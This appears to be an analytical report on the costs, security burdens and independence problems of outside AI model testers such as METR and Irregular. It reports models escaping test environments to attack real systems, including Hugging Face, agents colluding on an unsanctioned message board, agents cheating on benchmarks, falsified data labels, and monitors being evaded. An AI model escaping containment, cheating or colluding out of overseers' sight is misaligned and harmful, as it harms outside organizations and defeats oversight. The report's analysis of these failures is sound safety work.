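METR uses human baselines to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For most of its tasks, it hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.

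The cost per task is the number of successful attempts the tester wants, times the hours each takes, times the hourly pay, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. This assumes that failures take as long as successes and that the tester pays for both. At $150 an hour, slightly above the hourly equivalent of METR's lowest advertised salary for researchers, three successful attempts at an eight-hour task would cost $7,200 if half of all attempts failed. That is more than the computing cost for the whole base case.

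RE-Bench's human baseline consists of 71 expert attempts, each limited to eight hours. Together they could have taken up to 568 hours, or about $85,000 of work at that hypothetical rate. The chips for one pass by an agent cost at most $840. However, a tester pays for the human attempts only once and can reuse them for many models, as long as the tasks remain difficult.

Recent task suites have not stayed useful for very long. METR first published time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, most of which took its contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which took eight hours or more. In its progress report for the period to February, METR already called that suite "nearly saturated", meaning the best models solved almost everything in it. By May, it was warning that any measurement above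 16 hours was unreliable.

Testers that want to stay ahead of the models' abilities need tasks that take people weeks, and full human baselines for those are barely affordable. At $150 an hour and a 50% failure rate, three successful attempts at a 200-hour task would cost $180,000. Twenty such tasks would cost $3.6 million, more than 40% of what METR spent in 2024. Even one attempt at each task, with no failures, would cost $600,000, as much as Epoch AI's computing grant.

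Human baselines are hard to staff as well as expensive. A 200-hour task takes five weeks of full-time work, and few skilled professionals can leave their jobs for that long. Many may also dislike working without AI. When METR studied how much AI speeds up software developers, some refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to make the work faster.

Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), relies on estimates for much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well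 as more open-ended ones.

Some long tasks are cheap to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. According to METR, current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Testers can check whether an agent has succeeded without having a person do the same task, and they lose only a measurement of how long it takes a person.

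Open-ended tasks need people to score the models' work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Scoring a design takes much less time than producing one, but researchers must repeat it for every model, so the cost of their time rises with the number of models.

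The same is true of studies in which people work alongside a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but METR would need new participants or a new task to test the next model, because the original participants would already know how to improve the script.

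*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to find how much accuracy a tester loses by using estimated human times. METR's original analysis treated each human time as exact and ignored failed attempts, although someone who gives up after eight hours shows that the task can take longer than that. Counting those failures raised models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times for all tasks were off in the same direction by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

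The trend held up far better, with the doubling time for horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimates may therefore be good enough for measuring how fast models are improving, but they are a weak basis for saying how long a task a given model can handle. Even the trend could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

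### Will cheaper tokens solve the problem?

Token prices have been falling. This lowers the computing bill for a fixed test, in which the tester runs the same tasks for the same number of steps.

But tests change as models improve. McKinsey reports that an agentic task can use roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a coding problem that a model answers in one turn, and that companies' bills keep rising while prices fall. Its evidence comes from businesses, which have more choice than testers about how much work to give their agents. Once every new model solves a suite of tasks, the suite no longer measures anything, and testers need a harder one.

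METR's January 2026 estimates show the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every 109 days since 2024 on its original suite, and every 89 days on the larger one. At a slightly slower rate, doubling every four months, task length would grow eightfold in a year. If the number of steps grew in proportion, the tokens for one run in the worked example would cost about 34 times as much, even with caching. Token prices would have to fall by 97% in that year to keep the cost of a run the same. The increase may be smaller, because agents usually take fewer actions than people do, and software that summarizes the older parts of the record could reduce it to about eightfold. Prices would then have to fall by 88%.

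Prices for a given level of ability may fall that quickly, but a tester can't wait a year for a new model to become cheap, because test results are most useful around the time of the model's release. Cheaper tokens also don't lower the cost of human baselines, which depends on professional wages. Tests at the frontier will most likely stay expensive, while routine tests of older abilities become very cheap.

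### What a small budget does to the results

A short token budget makes a model look less capable than it is. An agent that needs 100 steps and runs out of tokens at step 69 gets the same score as one that could never have solved the task. In a test for dangerous abilities, this error makes the model seem safer than it is. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, but a tester that finds a shortfall still has to pay for longer runs.

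Spending more does not always improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling models to reason for longer reduced their accuracy in most cases. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. A tester can sometimes cut its bill by about nine-tenths without losing accuracy, but its staff need time to find the cheaper setup.

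With fewer runs, a tester is more likely to miss rare behavior. Apollo Research measured a 0.17% rate of falsified data labels in GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a tester that did 100 runs would see no falsification 84% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, it would need about 1,760 runs, which would cost $8,900 at the worked example's $5.07 each. That is affordable for one behavior in one setting, but much less so if a tester wants to check dozens of behaviors in several settings each.

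A tester with too few long tasks that have measured human times gets very wide confidence intervals. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra says the interval was wide mainly because the suite had few very long tasks, often with guessed human times, and because the model had solved nearly all of the suite. The interval is too wide to show whether the model could do a 40-hour task half the time. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

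Testers may also be tempted to save experts' time by not reading the records of runs. HAL's records showed that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the problems. They also exposed a leak of answers in one piece of agent software, so Kapoor and colleagues threw out results they had already paid a significant amount for. METR has also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. A tester that didn't read the records would have counted those runs as real successes.

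Researchers have looked for less damaging ways to cut computing. For older benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once, a tester can often cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the best comparable method keeps only tasks of medium difficulty and cuts computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* instead predicts from the early part of a run whether the agent will succeed, then stops the run. This preserved both success rates and rankings on three benchmarks. These methods suit a customer choosing between products better than they suit a safety tester, because an agent may misbehave only late in a run, and keeping only medium-difficulty tasks removes the hardest ones, which are those that would reveal a new ability.

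Testers could also share records of their runs, so that several groups do not pay for the same ones. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that if two groups used each expensive result, the field would save more than from all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. Sharing would help most with public models and public tasks. METR keeps some of its tasks private and will use only computing providers that retain none of its data. It could not publish full records of runs on the private tasks without revealing them.

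The simplest way to save money is to test fewer models. METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and in the summer of 2026 it still had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In the worked example, the computing for all three would cost about $15,500. METR probably has more trouble finding the one to two weeks of skilled work that each evaluation takes than paying for the computing.

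## Security as a fixed cost

A tester can cut its token bill by running fewer evaluations, but its security costs stay much the same, because one unreleased model needs most of the protection that ten would.

### What a tester has to protect

METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity. The least sensitive is material it has already published. The second category covers unpublished results about public models and the API keys for those models (credentials that let software use a developer's models on a particular account). The third covers the outputs of unreleased models, any reasoning that the developer hides from the public, and keys to models that are unreleased or lack their usual safeguards. The most sensitive category is developers' trade secrets, including details of architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents.

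A criminal might try to steal a model without safeguards from a tester for help with hacking, while a rival developer could steal the hidden reasoning and train its own model to imitate it. A tester also has to protect its own unpublished tasks. If they leak into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and the tester has to pay for new tasks and human baselines.

A tester that leaks one developer's secrets could lose the cooperation of other developers too. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR held confidential information from four competing developers. If one company's secrets got out, the other three would know that METR had failed to protect them, and any of the three could decline to take part next time. In its advert for a *Chief Information Security Officer*, METR calls it "extremely important" that developers, governments and the public continue to trust it with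 sensitive access.

A tester could avoid much of this risk by testing only public models, but it would learn less. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed METR to reach a conclusion about risk without the caveats its previous projects needed.

### METR's measures in February 2026

METR published an overview of its security measures in February 2026. METR did not say what the measures cost, but most of them clearly take up somebody's time.

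METR limits what each person knows by assigning information to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to closed off even from most colleagues. Staff put the level in the names of documents and chat channels. Recruits get one-to-one training with mock questioning, which takes up the trainer's time as well as their own. The training covers leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room display, or telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model. Staff also log slips and near-misses and review each one.

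METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone knows which model they mean. Only the researchers on an evaluation can run the model or see what it writes, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. This must slow research somewhat, because colleagues who might spot mistakes can't see the results, and someone has to carry improvements back from the private copy.

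To keep outsiders from using stolen passwords, METR accepts only phishing-resistant logins, and most services also require a preapproved device. METR's computers run only approved programs, so a researcher who wants to try a new tool must wait for someone to check it.

METR also collects activity logs from most of its platforms in one system, which searches them for signs of compromised accounts or improper access. Software handles some alerts by asking staff to confirm a new login, and escalates any alert still open after 12 hours. Someone has to write the detection rules, filter out false alarms and be available at weekends.

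METR gets security advice from outside experts and arranges security tests and audits at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses an organization's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Both types require staff to write down their procedures and collect evidence for the auditor.

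Security credentials are only as reliable as the firms that issue them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces unauthorized use of a restricted Anthropic model to a breach at Mercor, which followed one at LiteLLM. Fake security credentials from a third company, Delve, allegedly led to the LiteLLM breach. None of these companies is an outside tester, but testers rely on similar chains of suppliers.

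A tester's accounts do not list the time that staff lose to security as a separate item. If METR's 25 technical staff each lost half an hour a week and earned $394,000, the middle of its salary range for research jobs, the lost time would be worth about $123,000 a year. This cost grows with the number of staff, so it is not strictly fixed.

### The two incidents at METR

In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive models or data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built an application with AI and put it online behind a Google login. A flaw in the application silently turned off the login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and took an API key for METR's public-models account.

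The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed tokens worth about $600,000. The developer had given METR these tokens for free, so the figure is their commercial value and not a direct financial loss, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out. It still equals 7% of METR's 2024 spending.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff were used to heavy token use and spurious error messages during large evaluations. Its internal dashboard did not show all users the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding usage limits. And because METR was not paying for the tokens, nothing naturally limited spending, and there was no way at the time to set a limit on such a key. A tester that paid for its tokens would probably have noticed a bill of $200,000 a week.

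METR's published controls mostly covered its own computers and systems, and METR neither owned nor managed this machine. A Type I report would not have helped much either, since it does not cover what staff do after the audit date.

METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR then clarified its rules about keeping METR credentials on outside machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it could.

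In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR saw them probing its public systems, with heavy use of AI agents, and trying to trick its staff. It shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Staff who needed that data presumably had to stop work.

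Around the same time, METR had accidentally introduced a fault in the website where it publishes evaluation records, which could have let an outsider read unpublished ones. The site's database was supposed to hold data only from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the site's query service down in its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the fault. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it, and METR paid a reward.

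The attackers had interacted with the faulty service incidentally, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or read any private data. It concluded that nobody had accessed sensitive information in either incident, and called both near-misses. The evidence comes from METR and a consultant it pays. Still, METR disclosed mistakes that reflect badly on it, including some that outsiders might otherwise never have learned about.

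METR has since moved its public applications to a separate environment, shut down old infrastructure, logged more activity and bought more help from Calif. It has also hired a security lead and plans to add more security staff, including a full-time engineer. Its advert for a security chief describes a new security team that will take over work now spread across other teams, along with areas that "currently have no owner".

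### What two security engineers cost

The midpoint of METR's advertised pay range for application security engineers is $453,500. Two engineers at that salary would cost $907,000 a year in base pay, equal to 11% of METR's 2024 spending. Their pay would add about $91,000 to the cost of each evaluation at ten evaluations a year, roughly 17 times the computing bill in the earlier base case. At four evaluations a year, it would add about $227,000 to each.

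Smaller organizations can't shrink this cost in proportion to their size. A tester with a tenth of a developer's staff still has to manage logins, configure cloud systems and answer alerts, and hiring a fifth of an engineer is rarely practical. The same two salaries therefore take up a much larger share of the smaller organization's budget.

| Organization | Yearly spending | Two engineers' base pay as a share |
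|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research, 2024 | $1.5 million | 60% |
| METR, 2024 | $8.2 million | 11% |
| METR's current technical and operations staff, estimated at AVERI's rate | $15 million | 6% |
| Hypothetical larger company | $100 million | 0.9% |

Frontier developers can assign far more people to security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive, begun in April, that temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is more than four times the size of METR's staff in August.

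The 11% is a rough guide because it compares 2026 pay with 2024 spending. METR has grown a good deal since 2024, so 6% is probably closer to its present burden. But base pay excludes payroll taxes, benefits, consultants, software and audits, and a security chief paid at the middle of the advertised range would raise the total to about $1.4 million, or 17% of 2024 spending. The engineer would also do a lot of ordinary software work that METR would need anyway. Palisade's 60% is the least realistic figure, because an organization of that size would more likely hire a part-time consultant or do without the most sensitive access.

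METR's incidents reflected a shortage of staff attention as well as money. A rule against keeping its keys on personal machines costs very little, and so does checking a database before connecting it to a public website. But someone has to notice when the rule is missing or the check has not been done, and in a small organization that person usually has other work to do.

### A containment failure at Irregular

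Testers also have to keep the models they test from escaping the test environment. Irregular, a start-up, tests models' hacking skills for several frontier developers. In 2026, models from four of those developers reached the open internet from Irregular's test environment and broke into real organizations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how three incidents occurred, involving six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one exercise, the made-up target also shared its name with a real website. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27.

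Irregular had therefore not noticed the problem before its customer did. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Anthropic first dated the earliest incidents to April, then in September added one from January. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google also had incidents, and that Irregular attributed all four companies' breaches to the same issue.

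Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* partly explains why the company missed the incidents. Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. Ordinary monitoring software was little help because it flags most of the hacking that the models are supposed to do. EconoTimes reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also cited time pressures. Short deadlines make security more expensive because the tester has to do its checks beforehand or have enough people to do them during the tests.

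Britain's AI Security Institute caught a similar problem much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access, and some acted outside the exercise. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The two cases differ in other ways, but the monitoring saved the institute a good deal of time.

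Irregular's remedies will add to its fixed costs. It is expanding manual review of what models do in its tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, and that this restriction makes some tests less realistic.

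How much a shortage of resources contributed to this is debatable. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs another testing company, Gray Swan, suggested that even testers who followed every best practice probably needed new ones. Irregular takes a position between these two. It believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but may not be enough as models become stronger.

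In these cases, security failures have not so far driven every developer away. OpenAI said it would continue its partnership with Irregular, and Irregular was still operating in November. On the day METR published its account of its own incidents, Anthropic confirmed that it planned to have METR review the Claude incidents independently. But neither tester is known to have leaked a developer's secrets. Such a leak could plausibly drive away every developer at once, though nobody has yet seen this happen.

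### The conditions developers set

Even before these incidents, developers made security a condition of access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require testers to take "all actions reasonably necessary" to keep OpenAI's information confidential. That information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the tester's own work based on them. The excerpts don't specify a minimum number of staff or a type of certificate, so a tester has to judge how much security is enough, and OpenAI may disagree after a breach.

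Anthropic became much more specific about security in August 2026. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and resumed them with a set of practices in place. It has asked every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. By default, the test environment must connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision. Each task should be confirmed as solvable, because agents facing an impossible task are more likely to look for a way around it. During the test, an automated monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that breaks the rules and alert a person.

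The monitor's tokens are fairly cheap. In the earlier base case, a monitor that read each new piece of text once, at the same price per token, would add about $800 to the $5,200 bill. Staff cost more, since someone has to supervise the escape attempts and respond to alerts for as long as the test runs. If two staff at METR's middle salary for researchers spent three days on this before each evaluation, their time would cost about $9,500. Anthropic's published practices do not mention who should pay for it.

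In August, OpenAI announced its own review, covering isolation, credential handling, monitoring and incident reporting. A tester that works with several developers may soon have to meet several sets of requirements, and METR's security chief will manage that work among other duties. OpenAI and Irregular both want common practices, which would let a tester do most of the work once. Irregular is writing a white paper on these practices but had not announced a publication date by November.

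### Sharing security or working at the developer

Small testers could share a security team. Two engineers working 40 hours a week cover fewer than half of the week's 168 hours, while five could, in principle, keep someone on duty at all times. At METR's midpoint for base pay, five engineers would cost about $2.27 million. Split among four testers, that is $567,000 each, less than the $907,000 each would pay for two engineers of its own.

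Testers already share security staff to some extent when they hire a consultant such as Calif, which can serve many clients. If they shared more, one mistake could expose all of them. Irregular's faulty environment affected four developers because they all used the same supplier. A joint team with full access to four testers' systems could also see the secrets of every developer those testers worked with, which would undo the separation that METR maintains even between its own researchers.

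Sharing therefore makes most sense for work that doesn't require access to confidential material. Testers could jointly pay for staff training, policy templates, detection rules and the design of test environments, while each still ran its own systems and held its own keys. This would save less than a joint team, because every tester would still need someone to apply the shared designs and respond to its alerts.

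Testers can also cut security costs by working on a developer's premises, because the most sensitive data can stay on the developer's systems. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* describes the six days METR spent at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. A tester that kept such records on its own systems would have to protect them for as long as it held them.

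The saving is only partial. Staff still remember secrets after they leave, so the tester still needs confidentiality rules and training. It also needs its own secure systems for any work it does elsewhere, and it can't easily compare models from rival developers while working inside one of them. The arrangement also gives the developer more control over the evidence. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post, objects that METR used datasets OpenAI had assembled.

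A developer's test environment is not always safer. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's test environment, and Anthropic found that models had exploited various faults in its internal test environments, though none of these faults led to a breach of outside systems. A tester that moves its work to a developer's premises no longer pays for containment, but it has to rely on the developer to contain the models properly.

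## Dependence on a few developers for fees, tokens and access

Testers can depend on developers for fees, free tokens and access, including permission to work on a developer's premises. A tester that does without one of these may still rely on the others. METR takes no money from AI companies, so its fee dependence (the share of a tester's income paid by one organization that it tests) is zero. But METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and all five have given it access and tokens.

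Fees are easier to replace than tokens or access, because a dollar from a donor or another client buys just as much. A tester with enough money can also buy the tokens it would otherwise get free, at least for public models. But it can't get access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent, however much money it has.

A tester can have access to a developer's models for years without any right to it. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older statement, METR had received non-public access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements or access commitments. Those companies could presumably have withdrawn both at any time without breaking a contract.

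### How much income can come from one client

If a tester has *n* clients that pay equal fees, and fees make up a share *f* of its income, each client supplies *f*/*n* of that income. A tester funded entirely by four such clients gets 25% of its income from each. To keep each client's share at or below 15%, a tester funded entirely by fees needs at least seven clients, because six would supply 16.7% each. A tester with four clients can stay within that limit only if fees make up no more than 60% of its income.

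| Equal clients | Each client's share if all income is fees | Highest share of income from fees under a 15% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 25% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 75% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 90% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 100% |

There are few frontier developers. A tester that charged all five of METR's past partners equally would still need a quarter of its income from other sources.

Clients rarely account for equal shares of an evaluator's work. Apollo Research lists 18 contributions to developers' model reports, and 13 of them (72%) were for OpenAI. If Apollo's fees followed the same pattern, it could keep OpenAI's share of its income within 15% only if developers' fees made up less than 21% of that income. This is only an illustration, because the number of contributions doesn't show how much Apollo was paid for each one.

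The 15% figure comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants' code of ethics, on which many countries base their own rules. If a "public interest entity", such as a listed company or a bank, supplies more than 15% of its audit firm's total fees for two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the second year's audit before the firm issues its opinion. If the share stays above 15% for five years in a row, the firm must resign unless there is a compelling public-interest reason to stay and a regulator or professional body agrees. For other clients, the threshold is 30% for five years in a row, and the firm must consider an outside review but does not have to resign.

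The code allows an audit firm's fees from a client to exceed the 15% threshold for several years, as long as the firm deals with the risk. It counts everything the client pays, including consulting fees. If AI testers followed the code, they would have to count income from any software they sold to a developer along with the fees for testing its models.

The code divides a client's fees by the firm's total fees, which exclude grants. By that measure, four equal clients would each account for 25%, no matter how much a tester's donors gave. Dividing by all income, as in the table, better shows what share of its income a tester would lose if a client left. But it can make a tester look safer than it is if many of its grants are restricted.

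A tester that just meets the ceiling on the share of income from any one client will exceed it as soon as one client leaves. Seven equal clients each supply 14.3% of income, but if one leaves, the other six each supply 16.7% of a smaller total.

### Why expected fees can matter more than past ones

Linda DeAngelo's 1981 paper *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* explains how the prospect of future fees from a client can weaken an auditor's independence. In the first year, an auditor spends a lot of time learning the client's business. After that, it can do the audit more cheaply than a new auditor could, and switching would also cost the client money. The auditor can therefore charge more than the audit costs it and still keep the client. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent.

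Auditors compete for these future surpluses by charging little in the first year, sometimes below cost. DeAngelo argued that the threat to an auditor's independence comes from the surplus it still expects and would lose if the client dismissed it. Regulators had worried instead that the auditor would go easy on the client to earn back the first-year loss. But that loss is gone whatever the auditor does next, so it shouldn't affect later decisions.

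AI testers also have to learn how a developer trains its models, connect to its systems and meet its security conditions. The hypothetical tester described earlier loses $400,000 when a developer cancels a test. If it expects one such test a year for three years, it could lose up to $1.2 million by losing the developer. If a critical report would raise the chance of that from 10% to 30%, publishing it would have an expected cost of up to $240,000, compared with nothing for a tester that expected no more work from the developer.

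Nobody seems to have measured how much a critical report changes a tester's chances of being invited back. Evidence from accounting is also less worrying than the theory. In a 2002 study of US auditors, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between the fees a struggling client paid and its auditor's willingness to warn that it might not survive. They argued that auditors have stronger reasons to be honest, namely their reputations and the risk of lawsuits.

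In another 1981 paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that an auditor with many clients has more reason to be honest about each, because an auditor caught covering up for one can lose business from all the others. This incentive may be weaker for AI testers. Much of their evidence is confidential, which makes a cover-up hard to detect, and other developers would not necessarily avoid a lenient tester. Donors and governments probably would, so a tester with a lot of grant income may have more reason to be honest than one with the same number of clients and no donors.

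### What paid testers disclose

Among paid testers, Apollo and Epoch AI name developers they have worked for, and FAR.AI explains its charging policy. But none of the three appears to publish the price of a particular safety assessment or the share of its income that comes from each developer, so outsiders can't calculate how much these organizations depend on developers' fees. Listed US companies, by contrast, must disclose what they pay their auditors.

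Contracts may be part of the reason. OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidized model use or both, and that some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. However, its published contract excerpts treat the terms of the agreement as confidential, so a tester with such a contract may need OpenAI's permission to publish its fee.

The same excerpts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing research. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A tester that works for free may have to accept a similar clause. METR took no fee but still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

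### The investigation at OpenAI in August 2026

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much a tester can need from a developer that isn't paying it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). METR took no payment.

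METR accepted free credits for OpenAI's models, and the team used about $400,000 worth. That is roughly 15 times the salary cost of the three investigators' six days on site, which comes to about $27,000 at the middle of METR's advertised pay range for researchers. The team needed so many tokens because it had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, often millions of tokens long, and had to use other AI agents to read most of them.

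METR could have paid for $400,000 of tokens once or twice a year, since that is about 5% of what it spent in 2024. But it also needed help that it could not simply buy. Safety filters at first interfered when the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to study material about hacking, and OpenAI provided access without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast they could use its models from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. The increase made a big difference to a team with six days, because if the average record were five million tokens long, one reading of all 1,300 would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last.

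#### What was in scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the investigators could not look into either activity. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior.

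Three other topics on METR's earlier list were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behavior. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

These limits affected what the public could learn from sources other than OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened, a fact that comes from OpenAI's own report. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking its claims.

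#### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators had a right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also withheld some figures and part of one agent's name to protect its intellectual property. The public version opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

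OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting ...", but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

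This is close to what DeAngelo described, with future access at stake instead of future fees. It also goes beyond self-interest, because the public would lose something too if developers stopped inviting investigators. But either motive could have the same effect on a draft. Readers know about it only because the investigators disclosed it, which is a reason to trust the rest of their account a little more.

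#### For and against the arrangement

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin, argues that an investigation inside the company being investigated has a built-in conflict of interest. He calls the access a company grants "depth on loan". He contrasts this with US air-crash investigators, who do not sit at an airline's desk, read a flight recorder the airline selected, or let the airline edit the tone of their report. He also objects that nobody outside OpenAI can check the findings against the data.

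He also objects that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis, had taken part in the incident. In a shorter account with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol was responsible for about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from an unreleased model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

Wijk and colleagues argue that the work was worth doing because it brought in independent researchers while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They began with about 285 records that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300, most of them chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main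 message board. They also tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to records, to see how much was missing.

That largely answers the complaint that OpenAI chose the evidence, at least for the message board during the week of the attack, but not the complaint about scope. OpenAI had a say in which questions the investigators asked, so they could be right about everything they examined and still leave out the most damaging facts. Without the investigation, though, the public would have had only OpenAI's version of how its agents behaved.

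### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, needed permission from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most of METR's evidence on how the four companies used and monitored their internal models came from the companies themselves. For example, METR concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained that reasoning to look legible. A tester can't easily check this claim without access to the training process.

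METR could check some things directly. Its researcher at Anthropic, who stayed three weeks according to Wiblin, had access to internal systems and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR would presumably have learned as much about the other companies' monitors if it could have run the same exercise there. The quality of the evidence on each developer therefore depends partly on how much that developer was willing to show.

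A joint report is also weaker if developers can withdraw before publication without the tester disclosing it. Suppose five take part and the one with the worst monitoring drops out. Readers would see four fairly good results and not learn that there had been a fifth developer. The tester would also know that a harsh passage might lead a company to withdraw all its data. It might reasonably decide that a softer passage is better than none, but readers couldn't tell that it had made this choice.

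### Apollo's pilot and the other embedded assessments

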